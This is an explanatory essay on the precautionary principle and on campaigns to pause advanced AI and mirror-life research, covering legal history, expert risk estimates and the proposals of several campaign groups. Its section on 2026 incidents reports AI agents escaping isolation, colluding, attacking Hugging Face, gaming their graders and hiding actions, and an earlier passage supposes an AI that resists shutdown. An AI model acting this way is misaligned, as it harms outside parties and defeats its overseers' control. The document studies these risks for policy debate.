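# The precautionary principle and the case for pausing advanced AI and synthetic biology until they are shown to be safe

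## What the precautionary principle says and what a pause would stop

Some campaigners, scientists and scholars argue that work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and on some or all of synthetic biology, should stop until the people doing it show that it is safe. Synthetic biology means designing and building new biological parts and organisms, or redesigning existing ones. The argument rests on the precautionary principle, a rule of environmental and health policy that measures to prevent serious or irreversible harm can be taken before the science is certain.

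These critics most fear human extinction or something comparable. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the international law scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the principle to AI. They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one that "threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or would permanently and drastically wreck what that life could otherwise become. By this definition, people could survive an existential catastrophe but, for instance, live under machines they could never again overrule.

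### From German forests to Rio and Wingspread

The precautionary principle began with air pollution in 1970s Germany, where scientists and officials were trying to work out why forests were dying but could not prove the cause. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, they settled on a general rule that government should act before there is strong proof of harm when a threat to health or the environment might be serious or irreversible. In doing so, government should weigh the likely costs and benefits of acting and of doing nothing. They called this the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, the principle of foresight. It entered the German Clean Air Act of 1974, which aims "to take precautions against the emergence" of harmful effects on the environment, as quoted in the German Environment Agency's *Federal Immissions Control Act*. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying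 the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* describes an earlier Swedish act, from 1969, under which authorities did not have to show that damage would occur, as long as the risk was not too remote.

The precautionary principle changed German environmental law, which had taken the idea of "danger" from police law, as Calliess (2024) explains in *Planetary Boundaries, Precautionary Principle and "Climate Engineering" from a Legal Perspective*. Under that approach, officials could step in when experience allowed them to predict damage. The worse the damage, the lower the probability they needed, but a bare possibility was never enough. Precaution let them intervene earlier, on indications of possible damage that nobody had yet experienced. The German Environment Agency's *Precautionary principle* (Umweltbundesamt, 2021) adds that once the state has plausible or serious indications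 of a risk, the party causing it may have to refute them. The state's response can range from a demand for information to a ban, but it has to be proportionate.

Asbestos shows why people wanted such a rule. The European Environment Agency opens its history with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who described the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898. The British government did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998, by which time asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom.

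International negotiators took up the idea in the 1980s, first for the North Sea and the ozone layer. Governments extended it to the whole environment in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this principle, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific ..." to put off cost-effective measures.

Under that wording, a government can no longer defend inaction by pointing out that the science is unsettled. It can still argue that the measure costs too much, that the damage would be minor, or that it lacks the means, since states have to apply the approach only "according to their capabilities". The philosophers Turner and Hartzell (2004) argue in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that someone who takes no precautions conforms perfectly to the Rio wording, as long as they do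 not justify this by scientific uncertainty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a prominent critic of the principle, but in *Precautions & nature* (2008) he places Rio among the weak versions, which he thinks no reasonable person could object to.

The best-known strong version dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread in the United States. They complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt, leaving victims with the hard task of proving what injured them. Their statement, published in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It also places the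 burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

Whoever bears the burden of proof must supply the evidence, and loses the argument if they cannot. If a company wants to build something new and nobody knows whether it is dangerous, Rio allows a government to intervene before the science is settled, but doesn't require the company to show that the product is safe. Under Wingspread, the company must show that it is safe, and a lack of evidence counts against the company. Wingspread also applies to any threat of harm, while Rio applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage.

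Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends a version of this kind. Under his version, regulators presume that they should regulate any activity that poses serious threats, even when the nature or extent of those threats is uncertain, and the activity's proponent must overcome that presumption. Sachs points out that American law already treats new medicines this way, since the Food and Drug Administration reviews them before they reach the market. Other wordings go further. *The Precautionary Principle* (2006), a post on a trade-law blog, reproduces one under which decision-makers block a risky activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows" that the damage will not occur. Campaigners now make nearly the same demand about AI.

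Every strong version of the principle faces two disputes. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that strong versions forbid inaction as firmly as action, because both carry risks. The second dispute is over how strong the evidence must be before proponents have met their burden of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* treats the idea that they must prove safety with absolute certainty as a misreading.

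### The three parts of any version

There are some twenty definitions of the precautionary principle in circulation. Turner and Hartzell break them down using a scheme from the philosopher Neil Manson, who found the same three components in every formulation. The damage condition specifies the harm that triggers the principle, the knowledge condition specifies how much evidence must connect the activity to that harm, and the remedy is the action to take in response. Changing any of these produces a different principle, and people who think they disagree about precaution in general often disagree about only one component.

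The table applies Manson's scheme to the two classic texts and to two present-day demands. Mirror life, in the last row, means hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses.

| Version | Harm that triggers it | Evidence required | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | A threat, short of full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures, with no delay on grounds of uncertainty |
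| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, with cause and effect partly unknown | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| Pause on advanced AI | Extinction, or permanent loss of human control | Credible arguments and expert warnings, with no agreed probability | No more capable systems until developers show that they can control them |
| Pause on mirror life | Unchecked spread of an organism that natural defences fail to stop | Inference from known biology, with no mirror organism to test | No mirror cell until scientists show that it would be safe |

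The effect of an AI pause depends largely on which systems it covers. A pause on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would stop the next generation of models and leave existing ones in use. A narrower pause would stop only superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some critics worry chiefly that superintelligence will arise through recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a more capable one. Regulators cannot measure superintelligence directly, so proposals often use compute as a proxy. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

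The knowledge condition for AI is deliberately weak. Druzin and colleagues write that most experts who warn of extinction consider the risk too unclear to discount, rather than highly probable. Some campaigners put the odds much higher, but they need the principle less, because an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits already favours stopping if disaster is likely.

People who accept the harm and the evidence can still disagree about the remedy. Druzin and colleagues accept both and conclude that international law obliges states to regulate AI. That duty could lead to a halt, but states might also meet it with inspections or licences. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds of precaution: abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its size, and preparing to repair it. A pause is abstention, the most drastic of the four, so anyone who demands one has to explain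 why the milder kinds would fail.

The European Environment Agency's favourite early example of precaution is from 1854, when the London physician John Snow persuaded the authorities to remove the handle of a water pump that he suspected of spreading cholera. Most experts rejected his theory, and thirty years passed before Robert Koch announced the discovery of the bacterium. If Snow had been wrong, some Londoners would have walked further for their water. The case is good support for acting on incomplete evidence, but much weaker support for a remedy as expensive as a worldwide halt to AI.

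Mirror life is a simpler case. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed mirror-image forms, and living things consistently use one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and microbial predators recognise other organisms largely by molecular shape, so they might fail to recognise or digest it. Nobody has built one, and the most direct test of the danger would require building it. A pause would stop biologists from making a living mirror cell but allow nearly all their other work to continue.

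Other demands would cover much more of biology. One target is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties; the disputed kind makes pathogens more dangerous. Strobeyko's *Application of Precautionary Principle to Synthetic Biology Research* cites ETC Group, a campaigning organisation that wanted regulators to treat all synthetic microbes as "dangerous until proven harmless". That would apply the same presumption to a yeast engineered to make a drug as to a mirror bacterium, though it is much harder to defend for the yeast.

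Christopher Wareham and Cecilia Nardini, whose work Strobeyko reviews, propose a way to keep the three components in proportion. The greater the potential harm, the stronger the evidence of safety should be before work proceeds, and the less evidence of danger should be needed to prevent it. Existential harm is the extreme case, which is why advocates of a pause feel entitled to ask for so much based on arguments that would not, by themselves, justify withdrawing a pesticide.

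### Pause, moratorium, ban and pacing

A pause halts a stated kind of work until a stated condition is met. For AI, the condition might be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A moratorium is a pause that governments impose by law or that parties adopt by formal agreement. Strobeyko mentions moratoria on growing genetically modified crops in several countries, including Germany and Peru. A permanent ban has no condition that developers could meet to end it.

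Public debate blurs these terms. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, but, as Druzin and colleagues note, no pause followed. A six-month limit does not by itself shift the burden of proof, because work resumes when the time runs out, whether or not anyone has shown that it is safe. A demand to stop until safety is shown does shift the burden, because developers need that evidence before they can resume. If they never produce it, the pause can become a ban even though nobody voted for one.

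Pacing means slowing improvements in AI capabilities, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. For example, a developer might wait longer between generations of models or limit the compute for each new one. Supporters of pacing can share all the fears of people who want a pause and still think a full stop is unwise or unworkable.

The stage at which a halt applies also matters. Drug approval rules keep a medicine off the market while its makers continue to study it. Advocates of a pause on AI or mirror life want to stop development itself, because they fear the product could do damage before it goes on sale.

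### Why AI and synthetic biology come up together

That fear applies to both fields. Strobeyko notes that organisms reproduce and evolve, which makes the results of an accident hard to predict. An AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, and a sufficiently capable system might copy itself. No manufacturer can recall a microbe that has established itself in the soil, or a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Both could also spread across borders, so a country that bans the work would still be exposed to work done elsewhere.

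Societies usually learn to handle a new technology by correcting small failures as they happen. Calliess argues that this trial and error is appropriate only when the damage can be reversed. If he is right, the case for precaution is strongest where a single failure could spread and persist, as the escape of an organism or an AI system could.

A small number of firms build frontier AI, using specialised chips in data centres that draw as much power as a town. Biologists work in many university, company and government laboratories, often with modest equipment and DNA ordered from commercial suppliers. An AI pause would therefore bind few developers at first, each with a lot of money at stake. A pause in biology would have to bind far more people, though most of them would lose little if it covered only mirror life. The boundary would also be easier to draw in biology, because a living mirror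 cell either exists or does not, whereas dangerous AI, if it comes, may emerge gradually from the general-purpose models that people already use to write letters and software.

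## The case for stopping advanced AI until it is shown to be safe

The argument for halting work on advanced AI has five steps:

1. If people built a superintelligence and lost control of it, the result could be extinction or permanent subjection to machines, and nobody could undo either.
2. Many informed people think the probability of this is too high to ignore.
3. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe.
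4. If the first attempt fails, there may be no second one.
5. Developers should therefore stop working towards it until somebody does know how to make it safe.

Extinction is irreversible, and supporters of a pause argue that losing control of an advanced AI could be too, even though people can normally switch a computer off. They reason that a machine can't achieve much once it is off, whatever its goal, so a sufficiently capable system would have a reason to prevent a shutdown, perhaps by copying itself elsewhere or by behaving well until nobody could stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires a way to deactivate some systems safely, but Druzin and colleagues call the practical value of such measures debatable.

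The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They can't reliably tell from those numbers what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation. They can test it, but a model that has only learned to pass tests may look the same as a safe one.

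Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in TIME in March 2023 that people would not get a second attempt at building superintelligence safely. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has worked on the alignment problem since long before today's models existed. Researchers in most fields learn from their early mistakes, but in Yudkowsky's view, people who get superintelligence wrong will die before they can do so. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but nobody will have practised on the first system strong enough to resist correction. He thought that solving the alignment problem could easily take thirty years.

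The case for stopping depends mostly on the claim that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. If a reliable method existed, disaster would be less likely, the lack of a second attempt would matter less, and developers would have met the condition for continuing. Someone who expects today's methods to keep working as systems improve can agree that extinction is irreversible and still see no reason to stop.

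The argument also depends on a premise missing from the list, that stopping would make disaster less likely. It might not if only careful developers stopped, so supporters usually ask for a worldwide halt.

### The incidents of 2026

Supporters of a pause used to rely heavily on theory and laboratory demonstrations. They can now also cite some real incidents from 2026, in which AI systems under test got into other organisations' computers without permission.

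The largest incident took place in July. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to produce it.

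METR found no attempt to seize power. Many of the agents had received tasks that a mistake had made impossible, and they tried to fool the program that would score them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Agents recognised that the attack fell outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. In about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its actions, though only on a small scale.

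OpenAI could remove non-public information from the inquiry's report, but METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Some details may therefore be wrong, but the basic facts are not in dispute.

The US senator Bernie Sanders used the incident to announce a bill for an immediate pause. *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, as saying that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra was measuring from the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, when a lone agent might edit the test it was supposed to pass. She meant that agents had since become much more willing to cooperate, deceive and pursue ambitious projects, and that another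 jump of the same size might lead them to establish a lasting hidden presence inside an AI company.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four smaller incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 records, missed an incident from January 2026, which staff found only in August. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

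These were partly failures of ordinary security, and a sceptic could say that better engineering would have prevented them. The Claude models were also running without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with the released versions. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to the models' behaviour as well as the company's security, saying that the models engaged in motivated reasoning and were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also mentions a separate case that a configuration error cannot explain, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

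Such behaviour extends beyond two companies. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models for a METR report of May 2026. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and in some the agents tried to hide what they had done. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security alone will not prevent a repeat of the Hugging Face attack as agents become more capable.

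All this is good evidence that leading developers cannot yet reliably control their agents, but much weaker evidence that a failure would be irreversible. The Hugging Face attack wound down within days, and investigators could study it afterwards. Supporters of a pause see it as a lucky warning, because agents that were trying to fool human investigators, and not just a scoring program, could have hidden far more.

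### Expert estimates of the risk

Hundreds of AI scientists and company leaders have signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It gives no probability and does not call for a pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the risk above 10% within a decade. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to game their grading.

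Surveys cover more people but are harder to interpret. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of language technology researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They add that these respondents put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10% or higher, but that figure seems to come from a different survey, by the research group AI Impacts. The median answer in that survey was 5%, with nearly half of respondents giving at least 10% and a quarter giving zero.

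Critics reply that such numbers are subjective. An actuary can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of past fires, but no comparable record exists for superintelligence. The estimates also cover different events, such as a takeover within three years and extinction at some unspecified date. And people who fear AI are more likely to go into AI safety, so a poll of that field will tend to reflect that fear.

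PauseAI, an international campaign group, admits in a flyer that experts do not all agree on the risk, and names Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, as a dissenter. It argues that ignoring the other experts would still be "stunningly reckless". Druzin and colleagues also hold that a dispute over how likely the harm is gives no reason to set the precautionary principle aside.

Suppose someone trusts two experts equally, and one puts the risk of extinction at 20% while the other puts it at 0.1%. That person's own estimate should be about 10%, because the average depends almost entirely on the higher figure. To get below 1%, they would have to place more than 95% of their trust in the expert who gave the lower figure. With about eight billion people alive, even a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths.

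But the same arithmetic would let any sufficiently alarmed expert veto a technology. If a few well-qualified people announced that a new type of battery might kill everyone, their estimates would dominate the average. Disagreement is a reason for caution only when the alarmed side has an argument that the other side has not answered. For advanced AI, that argument is that there is no known method of controlling it, so the estimates add less to the case than their prominence suggests.

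### When each pause would end

If the reason to pause advanced AI is that nobody knows how to make it safe, the pause should end when somebody does. But the pauses campaigners have demanded would end in quite different ways.

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from an American nonprofit. It appeared in March, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. By early May, 27,565 people had signed, including the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

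Under the letter's proposal, laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write safety rules that should make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". People often remember the letter for this phrase, which sounds like a condition for resuming work, but the six months could run out before anybody had met that standard. A footnote supports the phrase with an international principle that AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk", which is a much lower bar. The letter's statement that confidence in a system's safety should "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects" matches the precautionary principle better.

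The Future of Life Institute, answering questions about the letter, said the drafters hoped companies would use the time to coordinate instead of racing. No laboratory paused. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that it was helpful for people to be debating different approaches to safety, but made no commitments on the company's behalf. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called the proposal "a terrible idea". Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he launched it that July.

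Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME, he demanded an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. His colleague Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, did sign, but the two argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that any superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding would kill everyone. MIRI therefore thinks the halt must last until the science is very different.

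PauseAI's demand also has no time limit. PauseAI (2024) proposed that nobody should train a system more capable than GPT-4 until developers know how to do so safely and the system would stay "under democratic control". PauseAI (2025) kept the condition but applied it to "the most powerful general AI systems", because developers had by then surpassed GPT-4. The group says that the alignment problem may be unsolvable and that, if it is, nobody should ever train such systems.

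One objection is that researchers may need to build more capable systems to learn how to make them safe, in which case a full halt could never meet its own condition for ending. PauseAI acknowledges this problem and proposes a way to approve certain training runs. Its pause is therefore closer to a licensing system with a strict default than to a complete stop, and whoever grants the approvals would have a lot of power over how strict it was.

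In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a narrower proposal, which would prohibit the development of superintelligence but let other AI work continue. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), gives the full text. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes an unusually mixed group of supporters, including the Duke of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI.

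Russell, who also signed this statement, understated its effect when he said that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Under a requirement for safety measures, developers know what they have to build or test, but scientific consensus depends on other people's opinions, and the statement names no body to decide when those people agree enough. Because AI scientists now disagree so widely, a determined minority could keep the prohibition in place for a long time.

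The condition of public buy-in has little to do with safety. People could reject a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe, simply because they did not want to live alongside one. The precautionary principle does not support stopping development on those grounds, though democratic theory might. The institute published a poll with the statement in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from the second figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because people can dislike the current rules, or have no opinion of them, without opposing the race.

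Calls for a halt became more frequent after the incidents of summer 2026. Sanders, in September, combined a pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, which no evidence of safety would lift. Later that month a coalition issued the statement reproduced in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The headline of Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the number of supporters. They want governments to halt the development, financing and sale of frontier AI worldwide, companies to stop work at once, and investors to withhold money. The moratorium would last until five conditions hold:

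- Independent assessors certify advanced models against internationally agreed standards before release, including effective containment and shutdown.
- Companies disclose what they spend on AI development and on safety, along with serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies have to identify and prevent harm to human rights and the environment, and they and their executives face civil and criminal liability.
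- Governments prohibit systems with capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including recursive self-improvement that could outrun containment.
- Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

Most of these conditions concern institutions rather than science. Parliaments could satisfy the ones on disclosure and liability within a year or two without any progress on alignment. The main exception is the demand for certified containment, which would be hard to meet for a system much more capable than its assessors. The coalition also has broader worries than MIRI. It mentions the existential threat but writes more about fraud, surveillance, weapons and lost jobs, so it would have reasons for a moratorium even if the extinction argument failed.

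The coalition also points to people inside the industry who now want to slow down. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) reports that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help "buy time". Sanders quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describing AI systems as "unpredictable and difficult to control", though Amodei's own remedy is to pace development. The signatories and Amodei share much of the coalition's diagnosis, but that does not make them supporters of a halt.

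Katja Grace (2026), who founded AI Impacts, thinks a pause without an end date is unlikely to become permanent. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, she compares the worry to a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as useful as its developers believe, people will not forget about it, and they can restart later. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation is minuscule next to the harm from too little. Her argument is persuasive if the danger is anywhere near as large as she believes. Someone who puts it at one in a million would give much more weight to the years of lost medical progress and growth.

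### Whether states already have a duty to act

Druzin and colleagues think that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI, whereas campaigners usually treat a halt as something governments are free to accept or refuse. The duty rests partly on the precautionary principle, which they say has become a general principle of international law and now covers any existential risk to humanity. It also rests on human rights law, which protects the right to life and so requires states to act against threats to life as well as to refrain from killing. By this reasoning, a state cannot wait for proof that AI might kill everyone before it regulates AI development.

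They also argue that no government is meeting this duty. President Biden's 2023 order on AI dealt with issues such as fraud and cybersecurity, and the Trump administration revoked it. California's governor vetoed a bill aimed at preventing catastrophic harm in September 2024. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention cover many risks to safety and human rights, but in their view neither directly addresses the risk of extinction.

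The weakest part of the argument is the legal status of the precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues admit that lawyers still debate its exact legal contours, and the United States has long resisted treating it as a binding rule. The right to life is better established in law, but China has signed and never ratified the main treaty that protects it, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Courts have also tended to limit the duty to protect life to fairly concrete dangers. The European Court of Human Rights has traditionally asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate" risk to someone's life, which would be hard to show for a machine that does not yet exist. The court has been more flexible about climate change, a danger that builds up over decades. In 2024 it ruled that Switzerland had breached human rights by doing too little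 about it, although the ruling relied on the right to private and family life rather than the right to life.

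## The case for stopping synthetic biology, in whole or in part

Friends of the Earth U.S., the International Center for Technology Assessment and ETC Group called for a moratorium on synthetic biology in *The Principles for the Oversight of Synthetic Biology*, published in March 2012, eleven years before the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI. Churches, trade unions, farmers' organisations and environmental groups endorsed the declaration. The Wilson Center's *Principles for the Oversight of Synthetic Biology*, a notice for an event about it, gives the number of endorsing organisations as 113.

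The declaration called on governments to halt the release and commercial use of synthetic organisms and their products. Laboratory research could continue under strict containment, as long as biologists had a reliable way to track and destroy each strain before they began experimenting with it. The declaration also called for an outright ban on using synthetic biology to change the human genome or the microbes that live in the human body.

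### The 2012 demand for a moratorium

The drafters worried most that organisms reproduce. Most pollutants thin out as they spread, but an escaped microbe might multiply, evolve and become an invasive species that nobody could remove. Many microbes also take up DNA from their surroundings, even from dead cells, so an engineered gene could outlast the organism that carried it. Escape might be easy for organisms such as algae, which readily become airborne and which laboratory workers could breathe in or carry home without noticing.

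Engineers had proposed building in a "suicide gene" that would kill the organism outside the laboratory. The drafters replied that evolution works against such a gene. If a mutation breaks the gene in one cell, that cell survives and multiplies while its neighbours die.

A litre of dense bacterial culture can hold about a trillion cells. If a suicide gene meant to kill escaped cells fails in one cell in a million, about a million cells in that litre could survive an escape. Adding a second, independent safeguard with the same failure rate reduces the expected number to one, but an industrial tank of 100,000 litres would still hold about 100,000 such cells. Cells that survived would not necessarily do damage, and microbes bred for a factory usually compete poorly in the wild.

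The drafters also complained that hardly anyone was studying these risks. They cited a Wilson Center review of American and European research funding, which found that the US government spent around $430 million on synthetic biology between 2005 and 2010. Only 4% of that went to ethical, legal and social questions, and the reviewers found no projects that assessed the risks of accidental release.

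The moratorium would have lasted until governments, with full public participation, had written a research agenda in the public interest, considered alternatives to each use, assessed the effects on health, the environment and society, and set up oversight that could keep pace with the technology. Like the conditions in the 2026 call for a moratorium on AI, these are mostly about institutions, so a government could meet all of them and still not know whether a particular microbe was safe to release.

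Gregory Kaebnick, a bioethicist who led a research project on synthetic biology, welcomed the call for more caution but thought the drafters had muddled it. In The Hastings Center's *Carefully Precautionary about Synthetic Biology?*, an essay from the same month, he approved of their starting point, the Wingspread statement. He read it as dividing the burden of proof between critics, who must describe at least roughly how an organism could cause harm, and developers, who must then show that the harm is no obstacle. He thought this clearer than the "prudent vigilance" that a US presidential commission had recommended, which did little to slow the field.

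Kaebnick complained that other parts of the declaration abandoned this standard. Nobody could ever prove that they had "fully considered" every alternative, he argued, so requiring this turned a call for precaution into a prohibition. The drafters also wanted special rules for the "unique characteristics" of synthetic organisms, but Kaebnick pointed out that modifying organisms' genes does not in itself give them any special physical characteristics in common. He wanted regulators to look at what each organism can do, perhaps through existing agencies. He suspected that the drafters just disliked the technology.

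Kaebnick also thought the moratorium was too narrow in one respect. Researchers had recently made a variant of bird flu that could probably pass easily between people. A moratorium on release and sale would not have covered that work, because nobody meant to release or sell the virus.

Governments never adopted the moratorium. Companies now sell medicines and food ingredients made with engineered microbes, and American farmers apply gene-edited soil bacteria to millions of acres of maize. No known ecological disaster has followed. This is good evidence against presuming that every synthetic organism is dangerous, and it supports Kaebnick's advice to judge them one at a time. It is much weaker evidence about the safety of an organism unlike any released so far.

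### Mirror life

The 2012 declaration briefly mentions mirror biology as a proposed safety measure. Some biologists had hoped that organisms built from mirror-image molecules would be safer than ordinary engineered ones, because they could not exchange genes with natural life and would struggle to feed on it. The declaration states that nobody understood such systems well enough to call them safe. In 2024, some of the world's leading synthetic biologists reached a much stronger conclusion.

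The danger comes from chirality, or handedness, the property of a shape that does not match its mirror image. A left glove has the same parts as a right glove, but it won't fit a right hand. Molecules in the body interact in much the same way, so a receptor that binds one form of a molecule may barely respond to its mirror image. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, gives the example of the acid reflux drug omeprazole, a mixture of left-handed and right-handed molecules. Esomeprazole, which contains only the left-handed form, works slightly better.

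An animal's immune system relies on this kind of fit at several stages. Receptors first detect molecules that are common on bacterial surfaces, and many of these molecules have a handedness. Immune cells then cut up the invader's proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body make antibodies. The enzymes that cut the proteins work poorly on mirror proteins, so a mirror bacterium might get past both stages. It could be dangerous without being adapted to humans. People with severe immune deficiencies can die from microbes that rarely harm anyone else, and everyone might be that vulnerable to a mirror bacterium.

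Outside the body, viruses and microscopic predators limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria. A virus reproduces by getting the cell it infects to read viral genes, which a mirror cell could not do. A predator might swallow a mirror bacterium but fail to digest it. Mirror bacteria might grow slowly, but their population would still increase if they multiplied faster than they died, and very little might kill them.

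Thirty-eight scientists made the case for stopping one part of synthetic biology, the creation of mirror bacteria, in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in December 2024. They could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They concluded that nobody should create one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders not to support attempts, and made no exception for mirror bacteria with built-in safeguards. They would allow research on mirror molecules to continue.

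The argument gains some weight from the people making it, who include two Nobel laureates and several pioneers of synthetic biology. Kate Adamala, the paper's first author, had been working towards a mirror cell before she gave it up. Experts rarely ask governments to close down part of their own field, though they sometimes exaggerate its importance.

The scientists' proposal applies the strong precautionary principle to a single organism. It avoids a problem that PauseAI acknowledges in its own demand, which is that researchers may have to build the dangerous thing to learn how to make it safe. Immunologists can study how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. Such experiments could weaken or strengthen the case for a ban without anyone making a living mirror cell.

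Scientists discussed the proposal at several meetings in 2025, including one in Paris in June and another in Manchester in September. Most participants agreed that nobody should make a mirror organism, and much of the debate was about which earlier stages of research to restrict. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, which advises governments but cannot bind them, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life.

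*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by the American research organisation RAND, suggests that scientists might be able to create mirror life in the next ten to 30 years. It is a primer for officials who may come across the idea in a briefing or a research proposal, and the fact that governments still need one shows that they are far from a treaty.

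### Objections to a ban on mirror life

Some scientists think the discussion is premature. When Cara asked experts how seriously they took the threat, one answered "Not at all", because nobody had come close to making mirror life. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, told Cara that going from mirror molecules to a working cell would be "an enormous leap". He accepted that a mirror bacterium could in principle evade biological recognition, but said nobody knows whether it would be viable or competitive outside carefully controlled conditions.

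Mirror cells are still a long way off, which is a reason not to panic but a poor argument against a ban. A ban disrupts the least while no company depends on the technology and few scientists have built careers on it. If mirror life turns out to be impossible, a ban on creating it will have done almost no harm.

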